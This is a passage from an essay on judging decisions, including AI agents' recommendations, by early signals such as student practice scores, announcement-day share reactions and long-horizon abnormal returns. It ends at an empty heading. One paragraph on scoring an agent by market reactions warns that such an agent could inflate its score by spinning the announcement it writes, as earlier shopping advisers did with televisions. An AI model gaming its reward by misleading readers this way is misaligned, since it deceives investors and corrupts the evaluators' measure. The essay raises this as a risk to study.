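An evaluator who looked only at the practice scores would have recommended both tools. On the exam, however, the plain chatbot lowered scores, and the tutor had no measurable effect despite its large gain in practice.

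The students' own assessments didn't match their exam results. According to an earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students who used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done better than they had.

The harm probably came from students copying answers. In most students' conversations with the plain chatbot, they asked for the answer or just copied in the question. The chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time. If its mistakes had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam questions that resembled the problems it got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for reasoning errors, by far the most common kind.

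The follow-up period was extremely short because practice and exam took place in the same 90-minute session, which the researchers repeated four times over a semester with different topics. The harm showed up in the exam because students no longer had the chatbot. An evaluator could have watched assisted practice for a year without seeing it. The experiment doesn't show whether the lost learning mattered months later or whether students caught up.

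Similarly, if a business owner's judgement gets worse while an agent is advising the business, the accounts may look healthy until the owner has to decide something alone. To measure that effect, the evaluator would have to take the agent away for a while or give the owner some decisions to make without it.

Early satisfaction is sometimes a good guide, even in education. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo and colleagues (2025) replaced ordinary homework with interactive GPT-4 sessions for some students in four high-school classes learning English. These students were more satisfied than those with ordinary homework and more eager to continue. They also learned no less, and one group learned significantly more. An evaluator who relied on their satisfaction would have been right to keep the tool, but wrong to expect every group to learn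 more. Satisfaction may have been a good guide here because the sessions, like the hint-giving tutor in Turkey, made students do the work themselves, but four classes are too few to establish this.

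## Can the market's first reaction stand in for the long-run result?

When a listed company announces that it will buy a rival or build a factory, investors who expect the decision to pay off buy its shares, and those who don't may sell. They are guessing how a decision will turn out, as someone rating a chatbot's advice does, but they lose money if they guess wrong. Finance researchers therefore often measure a decision's value by how far the share price moves in the few days around the announcement, even if the profits will take years to arrive. If this worked for an AI agent's recommendations, an evaluator could judge them within a week.

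### How a short event study works

An event study estimates the effect of an event from how a share price departs from its benchmark around that event. Suppose a company worth $20 billion announces an acquisition on a Tuesday. The evaluator first works out how its shares usually move with the rest of the market, using daily returns from a period that ended well before the announcement. The usual benchmark is the market model:

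predicted return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the shares move with the market, and α is their average return on a day when the market is flat. Suppose α is 0.02% and β is 1.2 in the earlier data. The evaluator uses these values to predict each day's return, then subtracts the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
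|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.5% | +0.62% | +0.8% | +0.18% |
| Tuesday (announcement) | −1.0% | −1.18% | −3.9% | −2.72% |
| Wednesday | +0.3% | +0.38% | −0.1% | −0.48% |

The three abnormal returns add up to a cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −3.02%. The window includes Monday in case the news leaked and Wednesday in case some investors reacted late. For a company worth $20 billion, that is a loss of about $600 million. If the acquisition caused the whole loss, investors expect the deal to leave shareholders about $600 million worse off over its lifetime.

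The argument for such a short window is that a share's price depends on all the profits investors expect, including distant ones. Healy, Palepu and Ruback (1990), in *Does Corporate Performance Improve After Mergers?*, give the example of two companies earning $20 and $10 a year indefinitely. If investors require a 10% return, the companies are worth $200 and $100. If a merger will raise their joint earnings from $30 to $35 a year, their combined value should rise by $50 as soon as investors hear about it. In principle this removes truncation, since the price that day already reflects the profits expected in every later year.

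Benchmark error is also small over a few days. *Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) puts the expected return on shares at about 0.05% a day. If the true β is 1.5 and the evaluator uses 1.0, the predicted return is too low by about 0.025 percentage points a day on average. That adds up to less than 0.1 points over three days but about 6 points over a year.

Noise is a bigger problem, at least for a single announcement. Kothari and Warner found that the typical standard deviation of daily returns on American shares between 1990 and 2002 was 5.3%, or 1.4% for the least volatile tenth. Over three days, these figures grow to about 9% and 2.4%, so a CAR of −3.02% could easily be chance, even for one of the least volatile shares.

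Researchers reduce noise by averaging over many companies, and short windows require far fewer of them. Kothari and Warner calculate that if an event raises share prices by 10% on one known day, a sample of six average companies is enough to detect the rise almost every time. If the same rise is spread over six months, a sample of 200 companies is enough only about 65% of the time.

The result also depends on whose shares the evaluator watches. *Mergers and Acquisitions* (Kaplan, 2006) gives an example in which two companies are worth $10 billion each, and merging them would create another $2 billion. One buys the other for $15 billion. The buyer's value falls by $3 billion because the target is worth only $12 billion to it. The target's value rises by $5 billion. An agent that recommended this purchase gave the buyer bad advice, even though the merger created value overall.

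### What happened after 47,000 announcements

All of this shows that a short event study can measure a price reaction accurately, but not whether the reaction matches the deal's eventual value. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020) tested whether it does in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, using more than 47,000 acquisitions that American companies announced between 1980 and 2018. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2026, with Ruidi Huang as a fourth author.

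The researchers calculated the buyer's CAR over three days and over eleven days, then compared it with several later outcomes. They checked whether the buyer wrote down the goodwill from the deal within five years. Goodwill is the part of the purchase price that exceeds the value of the target's identifiable assets, and a company has to write it down when the target turns out to be worth less than the company paid. About 15% of the deals with usable data had a large write-down, averaging 57% of the purchase price. The researchers also measured the buyer's return on assets, compared with its industry and its own past, in the first three years after the deal and again in years four to six. Finally, they recorded whether the companies completed the deal or withdrew it.

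CAR had almost no relation to any of these outcomes. Its correlations with them lay between −0.01 and 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. The write-downs and the two measures of operating performance were correlated with one another, at between 0.13 and 0.67, so they seem to share some information about how well deals went. CAR had a statistically detectable but tiny link with completion. A reaction one percentage point worse raised the chance of withdrawal by about 0.05 percentage points.

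To check whether anyone could have predicted the outcomes, Ben-David and colleagues built a simple model from facts that were public on the day of the announcement, such as the sizes of the buyer and the deal, the buyer's debts, whether it paid in cash or shares, and whether the target was listed. They fitted this model and one that used only CAR to the earlier deals, then tested both on the later ones.

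| Outcome | Variation explained by three-day CAR | Variation explained by deal and buyer characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| No goodwill write-down | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Return on assets, years 1–3 | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Return on assets, years 4–6 | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Completion | 0.0% | 14.8% |

The researchers say the characteristics predict outcomes "reasonably well", which seems generous for everything except completion. Still, a weak forecast from public facts was more accurate than the market's reaction on every outcome.

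The characteristics also separated companies by their later share returns better than CAR did. Over five years, buyers with the best predicted deal outcomes beat those with the worst by 8 to 11 percentage points when the predictions were based on the characteristics, and by less than 3 points when they were based on CAR. But the researchers fitted each year's models to the results of that same year's deals, and this hindsight probably helps a model with a dozen inputs more than a model with one.

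*The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, Ben-David's short summary of the study, concludes that a board would choose better with a basic checklist than by following the market's reaction. The evidence is that companies that withdrew from a deal after a poor reaction had worse returns over the next five years than companies that went ahead despite one. This doesn't show that withdrawing was a mistake, because a company that abandons a deal may already be in trouble, and nobody knows how it would have done if it had gone ahead.

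### The buyer's size and the deal's size

Ben-David and colleagues think CAR fails because an announcement also changes what investors believe about the buyer:

change in the buyer's value = value created by the deal + change in the value of the buyer's existing business

For example, a drug company might buy a smaller rival because its own research has failed. The buyer's shares could fall on news of the failure even if the purchase is an excellent response to it.

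Two purchases by Microsoft show how large the gap can be. When it bought the games company Activision Blizzard for $68 billion in 2022, its CAR was 2.42%, worth about $55 billion. When it bought the security company CyberX for $160 million two years earlier, its CAR was 2.25%, worth $33.5 billion. If the CAR measured the value of the CyberX deal, investors thought Microsoft had made more than 200 times what it paid.

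The researchers examined 140 acquisitions by Cisco, which makes networking equipment. In 91% of them, the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) implied a gain or loss larger than the purchase price, compared with about 27% of all the announcements. A loss that large is implausible because a buyer can't usually lose more than it pays, and a gain that large would mean the target's owners had sold for less than half of what their company was worth to the buyer.

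The dollar size of the reaction followed the buyer's size 6 to 13 times more closely than the deal's size. Ordinary price movements also scale with the size of the company, which makes this finding less informative. At the volatility of the calmest shares, three days of noise at a $1 trillion company comes to about $24 billion, whatever the company announces. Microsoft's 2.25% might therefore reflect no news about either CyberX or Microsoft.

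Withdrawn deals have the same ambiguity. If the first reaction reflected only the deal, cancelling the deal should reverse it. But after a negative first reaction, the price rose on news of the withdrawal only 53% of the time. The first reaction may have reflected lasting news about the buyer, or both reactions may have been mostly noise.

An evaluator averaging many deals needs to know which explanation is right, because noise cancels out across deals, but news about the buyer cancels out only if it is good about as often as it is bad. Kaplan gives a case where it isn't. Companies that issue new shares without making an acquisition see their share price fall by about 3%, since investors suspect that managers sell shares when the price is too high. A company that pays for an acquisition with new shares sends the same signal, so its CAR makes the deal look worse than it is.

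### In defence of the first reaction

Kaplan nevertheless preferred announcement returns to the other measures of success. Kaplan considered them accurate if investors were already well informed about the companies, the announcement reveals only the acquisition, and the acquisition is a surprise. In a large sample, announcements can reveal other news as long as it is unbiased. On this view, announcement returns could give the right average for a thousand deals even if they were useless for ranking individual ones.

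Researchers still rely on such averages. Golubov (2025), in *Beyond the shareholders*, notes that the combined value of buyer and target rises on average when a merger is announced, and that researchers generally take this as evidence of real gains. Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov (2025), in *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns*, found that combined returns in purchases of listed companies rose over four decades, and so did improvements in operating performance. This is consistent with the average reaction carrying information about the long run.

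Even after averaging removes most of the noise, the market's reaction doesn't always match the outcome. Ben-David and colleagues sorted deals into 16 groups by four characteristics that researchers often study. Small companies that bought relatively large unlisted targets and didn't pay entirely in cash got the best average reaction, +2.8%. About 25% of these deals ended in a large write-down, the highest rate of any group.

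Another defence is that the deal has to be large enough to matter to the buyer. Healy and colleagues studied 50 of the largest American mergers completed between 1979 and 1983, with targets averaging 42% of the buyer's size. They found a correlation of 0.46 between the two companies' combined market reaction and the later improvement in their cash flow, far stronger than anything in the larger study. Kaplan also cites a study of 41 large bank mergers in which each dollar of projected cost savings went with a rise of 58 cents in combined value. Investors in those banks seem to have responded to the details of the deal.

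Size probably explains only part of the difference. When Ben-David and colleagues looked separately at relatively large deals, CAR still didn't predict write-downs. Combined reactions did no better than the buyer's alone at predicting write-downs or operating performance. Healy and colleagues also used a much longer window, from five days before the first offer until the target's shares stopped trading. By then investors had learned more about the deal, so the correlation of 0.46 doesn't show that a three-day reaction would have worked.

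Anticipation could also hide a real relationship. If investors see a 60% chance of a deal that would add $100 million, the price includes $60 million of the gain before the announcement, and only $40 million appears in the CAR. *Revisiting acquirer returns* (Tunyi, 2020) found that buyers whose deals came as a surprise gained 5.4% to 7.5% on average over seven days, whereas the usual finding for buyers is close to zero. Early anticipation can also affect the benchmark, because a price that rises while the evaluator is estimating α makes later gains look normal. *The Real Merger Gains* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a correction for this and reports that the standard market model significantly underestimates the gains from mergers.

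But Kaplan points out that anticipation should shrink a reaction without changing its sign. Ben-David and colleagues also tried leaving out deals that had been rumoured and starting the window 41 days before the announcement, but neither change made CAR a useful predictor.

Defenders could also question the comparison with public characteristics. Investors knew the buyer's size and debt long before the announcement, so the price should already have included what those facts implied about its future. Only the surprise in the announcement should move the price, and a model could predict later profits from old facts even if investors had missed nothing. This seems to be a good reply to the results for return on assets, but it works less well against the gap in five-year share returns, because facts already in the price shouldn't predict later abnormal returns. To explain that gap, a defender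 would have to blame hindsight in the models or an error in the five-year benchmark.

### How many days make a reaction?

The case for a three-day window depends on investors finishing their reaction within three days. The best-known reason to doubt this is post-earnings-announcement drift. When a company reports unexpectedly high profits, its share price jumps and then tends to keep rising faster than the benchmark for weeks or months. After unexpectedly low profits, it tends to keep falling. Kothari and Warner trace the evidence back to a 1968 study.

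Suppose a company's shares have an abnormal return of 4% in the three days around its results and another 2% over the following three months. If investors were slow to understand the results, the true reaction was about 6%, and the short window missed a third of it. If the benchmark is too low for companies that have just reported good news, the true reaction was 4%, and the longer window added an error of 2 percentage points. The price data are the same in both cases. To decide whether the later 2% is abnormal, the evaluator has to trust the benchmark, and checking the benchmark requires assuming that investors reacted on time. Kothari and Warner wrote that research on long windows in general has not resolved whether such returns reflect mispricing or mismeasurement.

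For acquisitions, the choice of window can change whether the average deal appears to help or harm the buyer's shareholders. In the study by Ben-David and colleagues, the buyer's average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) was about +0.9% over three days, but −1.1% from two days before the announcement until two days after the deal closed. Deals took 74 days to close on average.

The longer reaction also predicted write-downs slightly better, and its correlation with five-year share returns was 0.12, compared with 0.04 for the three-day reaction. Some of that increase is automatic, because the five-year return also includes the weeks before the deal closed. A longer window gives investors time to correct their first impression of the deal, but it also picks up other news about the buyer, which makes the deal's effect harder to isolate.

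### Scoring an AI agent's recommendation

Most decisions by AI agents produce no usable price reaction. The shop and the warehouse in the earlier examples belong to businesses with no traded shares. Even at a listed company, investors seldom hear about a change of supplier or a cut in customer support, and they can't react to a decision they don't know about.

A public decision also has to be large compared with the company. Suppose an agent recommends a $50 million purchase that will create $10 million more in value than it costs. This should raise the share price by 5% at a company worth $200 million, but by only 0.01% at one worth $100 billion. If the small company's share price has noise of 9% over three days, an evaluator would need about 27 such deals for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the large company, the evaluator would need more than 400,000, even with noise of only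 2.4%.

The decision also has to surprise investors, which makes a good agent harder to evaluate. If investors learn that a company's agent usually chooses acquisitions well, they will pay more for the shares in advance. Each further success will then move the price less, and the agent's measured performance will decline even though its decisions are as good as before.

Finally, the announcement should reveal little else. This rules out announcements made on the same day as quarterly results, and purchases paid for in new shares are hard to interpret for the same reason. The announcement also shouldn't be when investors learn that an AI agent made the recommendation, because the price may then move in response to what they think about companies that rely on AI.

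When a decision meets all these conditions, the reaction is some evidence of its value, and the average reaction to many such decisions is better evidence. Using the reaction to train the agent would be riskier. If the agent also writes the announcement, it can raise its score by making the deal sound better, as the shopping advisers did with their televisions, although professional investors are harder to mislead than the simulated customers were. Honest announcements wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent rewarded for the average reactions that Ben-David and colleagues recorded would learn to recommend that small companies buy relatively large unlisted targets and not pay entirely in cash. Deals of that kind ended in a write-down more often than those in any other group.

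## Why can a long window measure the benchmark's errors instead of the decision?

Investors' first reaction to an acquisition is a poor guide to how the deal turns out, so an evaluator might prefer to measure what shareholders earned over three or five years, by which time most of the payoff has arrived. But the evaluator also has to estimate what the shares would have earned over those years without the deal. A benchmark that is accurate enough for three days can be badly wrong after five years, and its errors look just like an effect of the decision. An evaluator who follows an AI agent through years of running a firm or a portfolio has the same problem.

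### How a small monthly error adds up

Suppose 500 listed companies each put an AI agent in charge of their prices, and the agent makes no difference to any of them. An evaluator who doesn't know this calculates each company's abnormal return every month and adds these up to get its cumulative abnormal return (CAR). The benchmark predicts 0.2% a month less than companies of this kind earn.

If *d* is the monthly error and *H* is the number of months, the error in the average CAR is

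benchmark error = *d* × *H*

Noise grows more slowly, because good and bad months partly cancel. If one company's monthly abnormal return has a standard deviation of *s*, and the months are independent, the noise in its CAR after *H* months is *s* × √*H*. Averaging over *N* independent companies divides this by √*N*:

standard error = *s* × √(*H* / *N*)

To decide whether an effect is real, researchers usually divide the measured effect by its standard error. The result is the *t*-value. If the agent has no effect and the benchmark is right, a *t*-value beyond 1.96 in either direction turns up only 5% of the time, so researchers commonly treat such a value as evidence of an effect. Here the benchmark error alone produces an average *t*-value of

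spurious *t* = (*d* / *s*) × √(*H* × *N*)

With *s* at 12%, a plausible figure for a single share, the results for 500 companies are as follows.

| Window | Error in average CAR | Standard error | Spurious *t*-value | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4 | 7% |
| 12 months | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 36 months | 7.2% | 3.2% | 2.2 | 61% |
| 60 months | 12.0% | 4.2% | 2.9 | 82% |

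From about month 28 onward, an evaluator is more likely than not to conclude that a useless agent works. Reporting the average monthly return instead of the total doesn't help, because the benchmark's error stays at 0.2% while the standard error shrinks, and the *t*-value is the same either way.

Evaluating more companies makes the mistake more likely. With 2,000 companies, the spurious *t*-value reaches 2.6 after a year. With one company, it is about 0.1 even after five years, because the noise in a single share's CAR is then around 93%. Someone evaluating one company probably won't report a false discovery, though their estimate is still 12 percentage points too high on average. A developer whose agent runs thousands of businesses is more likely to report one, and will also be more confident in the result.

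The calculation treats *d* as bad luck, but an agent that picks investments can make it worse. If a developer tries many agents and keeps the one with the highest five-year CAR, that agent will tend to hold the kinds of shares whose returns the benchmark underestimates.

### Fama's case against long-run anomalies

By the late 1990s, finance journals had published many studies in which share prices kept drifting for years after an event. These findings seemed to show that investors were slow to understand news, or overreacted to it and then corrected themselves. Fama (1998) argued in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance* that most of the drift came from chance or from the way researchers had measured it.

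As with the drift after earnings announcements, an abnormal return could mean that investors are wrong or that the model of expected returns is wrong. Every model fails to describe some returns. These errors hardly matter over a few days, but over years they grow faster than the noise, as in the table above.

Fama distinguished two sources of error. The model may be wrong in general, as when the standard one underestimated the returns of small companies. Even a perfect model would miss patterns that occur by chance in a particular period. Because of this second error, an AI agent that held energy companies during five good years for energy would seem skilled, however carefully the evaluator had adjusted for risk.

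To support the argument, Fama remeasured the anomalies in different ways. In one of the most striking, money invested in companies that had just sold new shares grew over five years to only about 70% of what it would have become in other companies of similar size. But many of these companies were also priced high relative to their accounting value, and such companies had low returns in that period whether or not they sold shares. When researchers compared newly listed companies with others similar in both size and price relative to accounting value, the ratio rose from 70% to slightly over 100%.

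Other findings failed in a different period. Shares beat their benchmark by about 7% in the year after stock splits between 1975 and 1991, but showed no drift after splits between 1927 and 1959. Many effects also shrank when researchers gave large companies more weight. After mergers, the buyers' abnormal return was −0.25% a month (*t* = −3.49) when every company counted equally, and −0.11% (*t* = −1.55) when companies were weighted by size. Fama accepted that the drift after earnings announcements had survived such checks.

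Fama's rule was that an anomaly is probably an illusion if a reasonable change of method makes it disappear. The rule is harsh, since a researcher who tries enough benchmarks can make many real effects disappear too. Loughran and Ritter (2000), in *Uniformly least powerful tests of market efficiency*, objected that different methods weight the same events differently, so their results should differ predictably. On this view, an effect that is strong among small companies and weak among large ones may simply be an effect on small companies. But Fama had already pointed out in 1998 that the models are also least reliable for small companies, and we can't tell from the returns alone which explanation is right.

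For an evaluator of AI agents, the rule is more useful for flagging doubtful results than for judging skill. If an agent's five-year lead over one reasonable benchmark disappears against another, the lead isn't yet evidence of skill, but its disappearance doesn't show that the agent lacks skill either.

### Adding returns or compounding them

Researchers also disagree about how to combine the months. A CAR adds them up. A buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR) compounds them, as an investor's money would, and then subtracts the compounded return on the benchmark:

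BHAR = (1 + *R*₁)(1 + *R*₂)…(1 + *R*ₕ) − (1 + *B*₁)(1 + *B*₂)…(1 + *B*ₕ)

Here *R* is the company's return in each month and *B* is the benchmark's.

Barber and Lyon argued in 1997 that BHAR is a better measure than CAR because it reflects what an investor actually earns. Suppose a share rises by 50% and then falls by 50% while the benchmark stays flat. The CAR is zero, but someone who held the share has lost a quarter of their money, so an agent with that record shouldn't get a neutral score.

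Fama preferred either CAR or an average of monthly returns, because compounding can make an effect seem to keep growing after it has stopped. In Fama's example, a company earns 10% in the year after an event while its benchmark earns nothing. Over the next four years both double in value. The BHAR is 10% after one year and 20% after five, although nothing abnormal happened after the first year. In real data, the 7% gain after stock splits grew to a BHAR of about 12% after three years, with almost no abnormal return in the second and third.

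Both figures in the example are correct, but they measure different things. If a portfolio agent makes one good choice in its first year and then copies the index for four, its owner ends up 20 cents ahead of the index for every dollar invested. A buyer who wants to know whether the agent is still choosing well should look at the later years separately. Dividing one final value by the other, instead of subtracting, also removes the apparent growth in the agent's lead, because 2.2 / 2.0 is still 1.1.

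### Why a diversified benchmark can mislead

BHAR has another problem when the benchmark is an index or another large group of shares, because the benchmark then has to match the company's volatility as well as its expected return (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025, *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*). Large swings reduce compounded growth, and an index swings less than a single share because its members' ups and downs partly cancel.

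Suppose a share has an equal chance of rising or falling by 20% each year, while an index stays flat. Both have an expected return of zero. After two years, $100 in the share is worth one of four equally likely amounts: $144, $96, $96 or $64. The average is $100, but the share is behind the index in three of the four cases. The share's average growth rate, which Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu use in their derivation, is negative.

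With thousands of companies, the average BHAR can still be right because a few very large gains offset many small losses, but the typical company will seem to have failed. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Event Study Methodology*, Ang and Zhang (2015) compared randomly chosen companies with portfolios of similar ones. After five years, the average BHAR was close to zero, but the median was about −25%. When they instead compared each company with a single similar company, the median was zero.

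An evaluator with one agent sees only one outcome. If the agent holds shares in ten companies and the benchmark is an index of 500, the agent will probably trail the index over five years even if its choices are no worse than average. It would be fairer to compare the agent with other ten-company portfolios of similar risk.

### Overlapping windows and calendar-time portfolios

The opening calculation assumed that the 500 companies' results were independent. Three-day results are nearly independent unless the events fall on the same dates. But most three-year windows overlap, so the same recession or boom affects many of the companies at once.

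Even a weak link between them matters a great deal. If the correlation between any two companies' abnormal returns is ρ, an evaluator who ignores it makes the *t*-value too large by a factor of

√(1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

Kothari and Warner put ρ at about 0.02 to 0.03 for one-year BHARs. At 0.02, the factor is 1.73 for 100 companies. For 500 companies it is about 3.3, so they contain only as much information as 46 independent companies. Mitchell and Stafford (1997), in *Managerial Decisions and Long-Term Stock Price Performance*, found that the usual method made *t*-values up to four times too large. After correcting for this, they found almost no reliable abnormal performance.

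The correlation could be higher among businesses run by AI agents. Five hundred shops that use the same model may all raise prices in the same week or misjudge the same holiday season. An evaluator who counts them as 500 independent tests of the agent will be far too confident in the result.

A calendar-time portfolio deals with this by turning all the events into one series of returns. For a three-year window, the researcher follows these steps:

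1. In each calendar month, form a portfolio of every company that had the event in the previous 36 months.
2. Calculate the portfolio's return for that month.
3. Repeat for every month in the study, adding companies when they have the event and dropping them after 36 months.
4. Compare the series with the returns that a model predicts.

The usual model for the last step is the three-factor model, which Fama developed with Kenneth French:

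portfolio return − safe return = *a* + *b* × market + *c* × size + *v* × value

"Market" is the month's return on all shares minus the safe return. "Size" is the return on small companies minus that on large ones, and "value" is the return on companies cheap relative to their accounting value minus that on expensive ones. The intercept, *a*, is the average monthly abnormal return. If the companies tend to rise and fall together, the portfolio's return varies more from month to month. This raises the standard error of *a*, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate each correlation.

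The calendar-time method can give a very different answer from BHAR. In results Fama cites for companies that bought back their own shares, the three-year BHAR was 19% for ordinary repurchases and 9% for formal offers to shareholders. A calendar-time portfolio of both kinds had a statistically insignificant abnormal return of 0.11% a month, or about 4% over three years. Some of the gap comes from the change of benchmark, since the BHARs were measured against portfolios of similar companies and the calendar-time return against the three-factor model.

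Loughran and Ritter argued that calendar-time tests miss real mispricing because they usually give each month the same weight, which gives too little weight to the periods with the most information. Companies choose when to sell shares, and they may do so most often when investors are overpaying. Suppose 90 companies sell shares in a year of high prices and later lose 10%, and ten sell in an ordinary year and lose nothing. The average loss per company is 9%, but if each year counts equally it is 5%.

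Fama's 1998 paper had already answered a similar objection from a referee by suggesting that researchers give more weight to months with more precise estimates, which are generally those with more companies. This answers part of the objection, but Loughran and Ritter also pointed out a problem that is harder to fix. The comparison portfolios contain companies that have had the event themselves, which hides some of its effect. Evaluators of AI agents may face this problem increasingly often. If most of the rival shops in a benchmark have also adopted agents, the comparison measures one agent against others and leaves out any gain or loss they share.

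### Testing the tests on random dates

A direct way to check these methods is to test for the effects of events that never happened. Ang and Zhang drew 250 samples of 1,000 American companies, gave each company a random event date between 1980 and 1992, and tested for abnormal returns. A test with a stated false-positive rate of 5% should find an effect in about 5% of the samples. With 250 samples, anything from 2.3% to 7.7% is consistent with a 5% rate.

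The table gives the share of samples in which each test found an effect that wasn't there. The *t*-test checks whether the average abnormal return is zero. The sign test only counts how many companies beat their benchmark.

| Method | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| BHAR against a portfolio of similar size and value, *t*-test | 4.0% | 11.2% | 17.6% |
| BHAR against the same portfolio, sign test | 75.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
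| BHAR against the most closely correlated company, *t*-test | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| BHAR against the most closely correlated company, sign test | 9.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| Calendar-time portfolio, three-factor model | 2.0% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Calendar-time portfolio, four-factor model | 25.2% | 75.6% | 94.0% |

The sign test fails against a portfolio because most single shares return less than a diversified group. It works well over three and five years when the benchmark is one similar company. Barber and Lyon had also found that a single matched company gave more reliable tests than a portfolio.

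The four-factor model's failure is more surprising because its added factor, momentum, should make it describe returns better. Momentum is the tendency of shares that have risen recently to keep rising. The researchers found that the model produced false effects in almost every five-year sample, and they blamed overfitting. Most of these false effects were gains. When the researchers lowered the companies' returns by an average of about 24% over five years, the test detected the loss in only 1.2% of samples because the false gains hid it.

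More detail in a benchmark can also help. When Ang and Zhang matched the portfolios on β as well as on size and value, the *t*-test's false-positive rate at five years fell from 17.6% to 3.6%. But an evaluator couldn't easily have predicted that this refinement would help when another did so much damage.

A test also has to detect real effects. When the researchers subtracted 20% from every company's five-year return, the sign test against the most closely correlated company detected the loss in 99% of samples, and the *t*-test against the same company detected it in 50%. The calendar-time test with three factors detected a loss of about 24% in 58% of samples, which gives Loughran and Ritter's complaint some support at five years. The calendar-time test had much better power at three years.

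These results probably overstate how well the sign test works. Subtracting the same amount from every company favors a test that counts winners and losers, whereas real decisions help some companies and hurt others. An agent that backs many failures and one enormous success could make its owner rich and still do badly on a sign test.

The samples were also random, but companies that make acquisitions or hire AI agents are not a random sample. Kothari and Warner report that both the calendar-time method and improved versions of BHAR give too many false findings in non-random samples, and they conclude that neither approach is clearly better.

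Before judging an agent over three years, an evaluator could apply the same benchmark to similar businesses that had no agent during those years. If their results also differ from the benchmark by 7%, the first 7% of the agent's apparent effect is probably benchmark error.

### When the usual estimates fail

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu explain where such errors come from. In the simplest case, with the market as the only factor, the benchmark error in one period is

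error = (true β − estimated β) × market return

The benchmark's error is small when the estimate of β is good or the market barely moves. It becomes large in volatile periods, over long windows, and when the timing of events depends on market conditions.

The first problem can distort results even over a short window. In November 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary, and the shares of banks with connections to him rose. An earlier study had treated the rise as the value of political connections. But the connected banks had an average β of 1.43, against 0.83 for the other financial companies in the comparison, and the market was rising by over 6% a day. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu calculate that the difference in β alone would have produced a gap of about 4 percentage points on the first day. When they built a better comparison from all listed companies,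 the estimated effect of connections fell from 1–2% to almost zero.

Over long windows, an error in β can distort the result even when the market does nothing unusual. Shares return about 6% a year more than safe investments, so an estimate of β that is wrong by 0.1 produces an error of about 1.8% over three years. An estimate that is wrong by 0.4 would produce the 0.2% a month in the opening example. Spreading events over many dates doesn't remove the error, because the market's extra return is positive on average and so keeps shifting the result in the same direction.

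To study timing, the researchers simulated an event that raised share prices by 3% and tended to occur on days when small companies did well. A benchmark that used only the market overstated the effect by 2.7 percentage points, nearly doubling it. A simple comparison with companies that hadn't had the event showed almost no error, as long as the companies that had it were chosen at random. Both groups gained equally from the good day for small companies, so the gain cancelled out.

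The researchers also examined 14,847 real acquisitions. Two very different methods gave similar average abnormal returns for the buyers over three days, 0.8% and 0.7%, but disagreed widely over a year. In the year before the deal, the buyers' shares had risen by 0.14% a day, while the market rose by 0.05%. Standard models treated much of this gap as permanent, with an α of 0.08% a day. Soon after the announcement, the buyers' returns fell back to the market's. If that would have happened without the acquisition, a benchmark that still includes the extra 0.08% a day will show a loss of about 20% over 250 trading days that the acquisition didn't cause.

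Companies may also bring in an AI agent at unusual times. Suppose a shop starts using one after a terrible year, and the benchmark projects that the decline will continue. Any ordinary recovery will then count as the agent's achievement. If a fast-growing shop starts using the same agent just before its growth slows, the agent will look harmful. In both cases the error gets larger every month.

### Building a comparison from other companies

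An evaluator can construct a synthetic control, a weighted mix of companies that didn't make the decision, instead of choosing the factors in advance. The evaluator chooses weights so that the mix moved as closely as possible with the company that made the decision in the period before it. For a shop that hands its pricing to an agent, the best mix might be 50% of shop A, 30% of shop B and 20% of shop C. If the mix later earns $40,000 in a month and the agent's shop earns $43,000, the estimated effect is $3,000.

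With this method, the evaluator doesn't need to know why the shops move together. If they all depend on tourism, a mix that follows the agent's shop closely through several seasons will probably depend on it to a similar degree, even if nobody has measured that dependence. A related method, generalized synthetic control (Gsynth), statistically finds the patterns that the comparison companies share and then estimates how strongly each pattern affects the agent's company.

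Both methods still assume that the relationship between the company and its comparison stays stable after the decision, and that the decision didn't affect the company before the evaluator's starting date. A mix of comparison companies that closely matches the company must also exist. The proof that synthetic controls converge on the right answer requires many earlier periods and many comparison companies. A shop with six months of accounts has too few periods to meet that condition, and a mix may fit them well by chance.

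The stability assumption is a particular problem for agents because a portfolio agent can change its holdings in an afternoon, making its past returns a poor guide to its risk. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu designed their method to estimate the average effect on a group of companies. They consider the noise in a single company's result "insurmountable", so we can't learn much from a synthetic control about one agent running one firm.

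### Losing bidders as a benchmark

Sometimes two or more companies compete to buy the same target, and the contest could have gone either way. Malmendier, Moretti and Peters used the losers of such contests as a benchmark for the winners. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu later used the same idea to test the other methods. They took the half of the contests that lasted longest, assuming that the bidders in a long contest were evenly matched, and followed the companies from three years before the first bid to three years after the contest. The contests lasted about a year on average.

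The winners and losers had almost the same β before the contest, 1.15 and 1.11, but the losers' returns moved more like those of companies that are cheap relative to their accounting value.

The winners' shares fell by a small but statistically significant amount compared with the losers'. The standard models fitted the years before the contest well but then showed large, growing losses. The ordinary synthetic control also drifted well below the losers' benchmark, and only Gsynth came close to it. The researchers concluded that, for long windows, comparisons like the one with losing bidders are far better than any of the models.

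This result counts more against synthetic controls than against the older methods, because the researchers had recommended synthetic controls as the improvement. The result depends on accepting the losers as the right standard. Losing can have its own effects, for instance if the loser then buys something worse. The comparison is then between winning and losing, which isn't quite the same as between buying and not buying. Close contests are also a small and unusual group of deals.

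### Why a near-identical case is better than a formula

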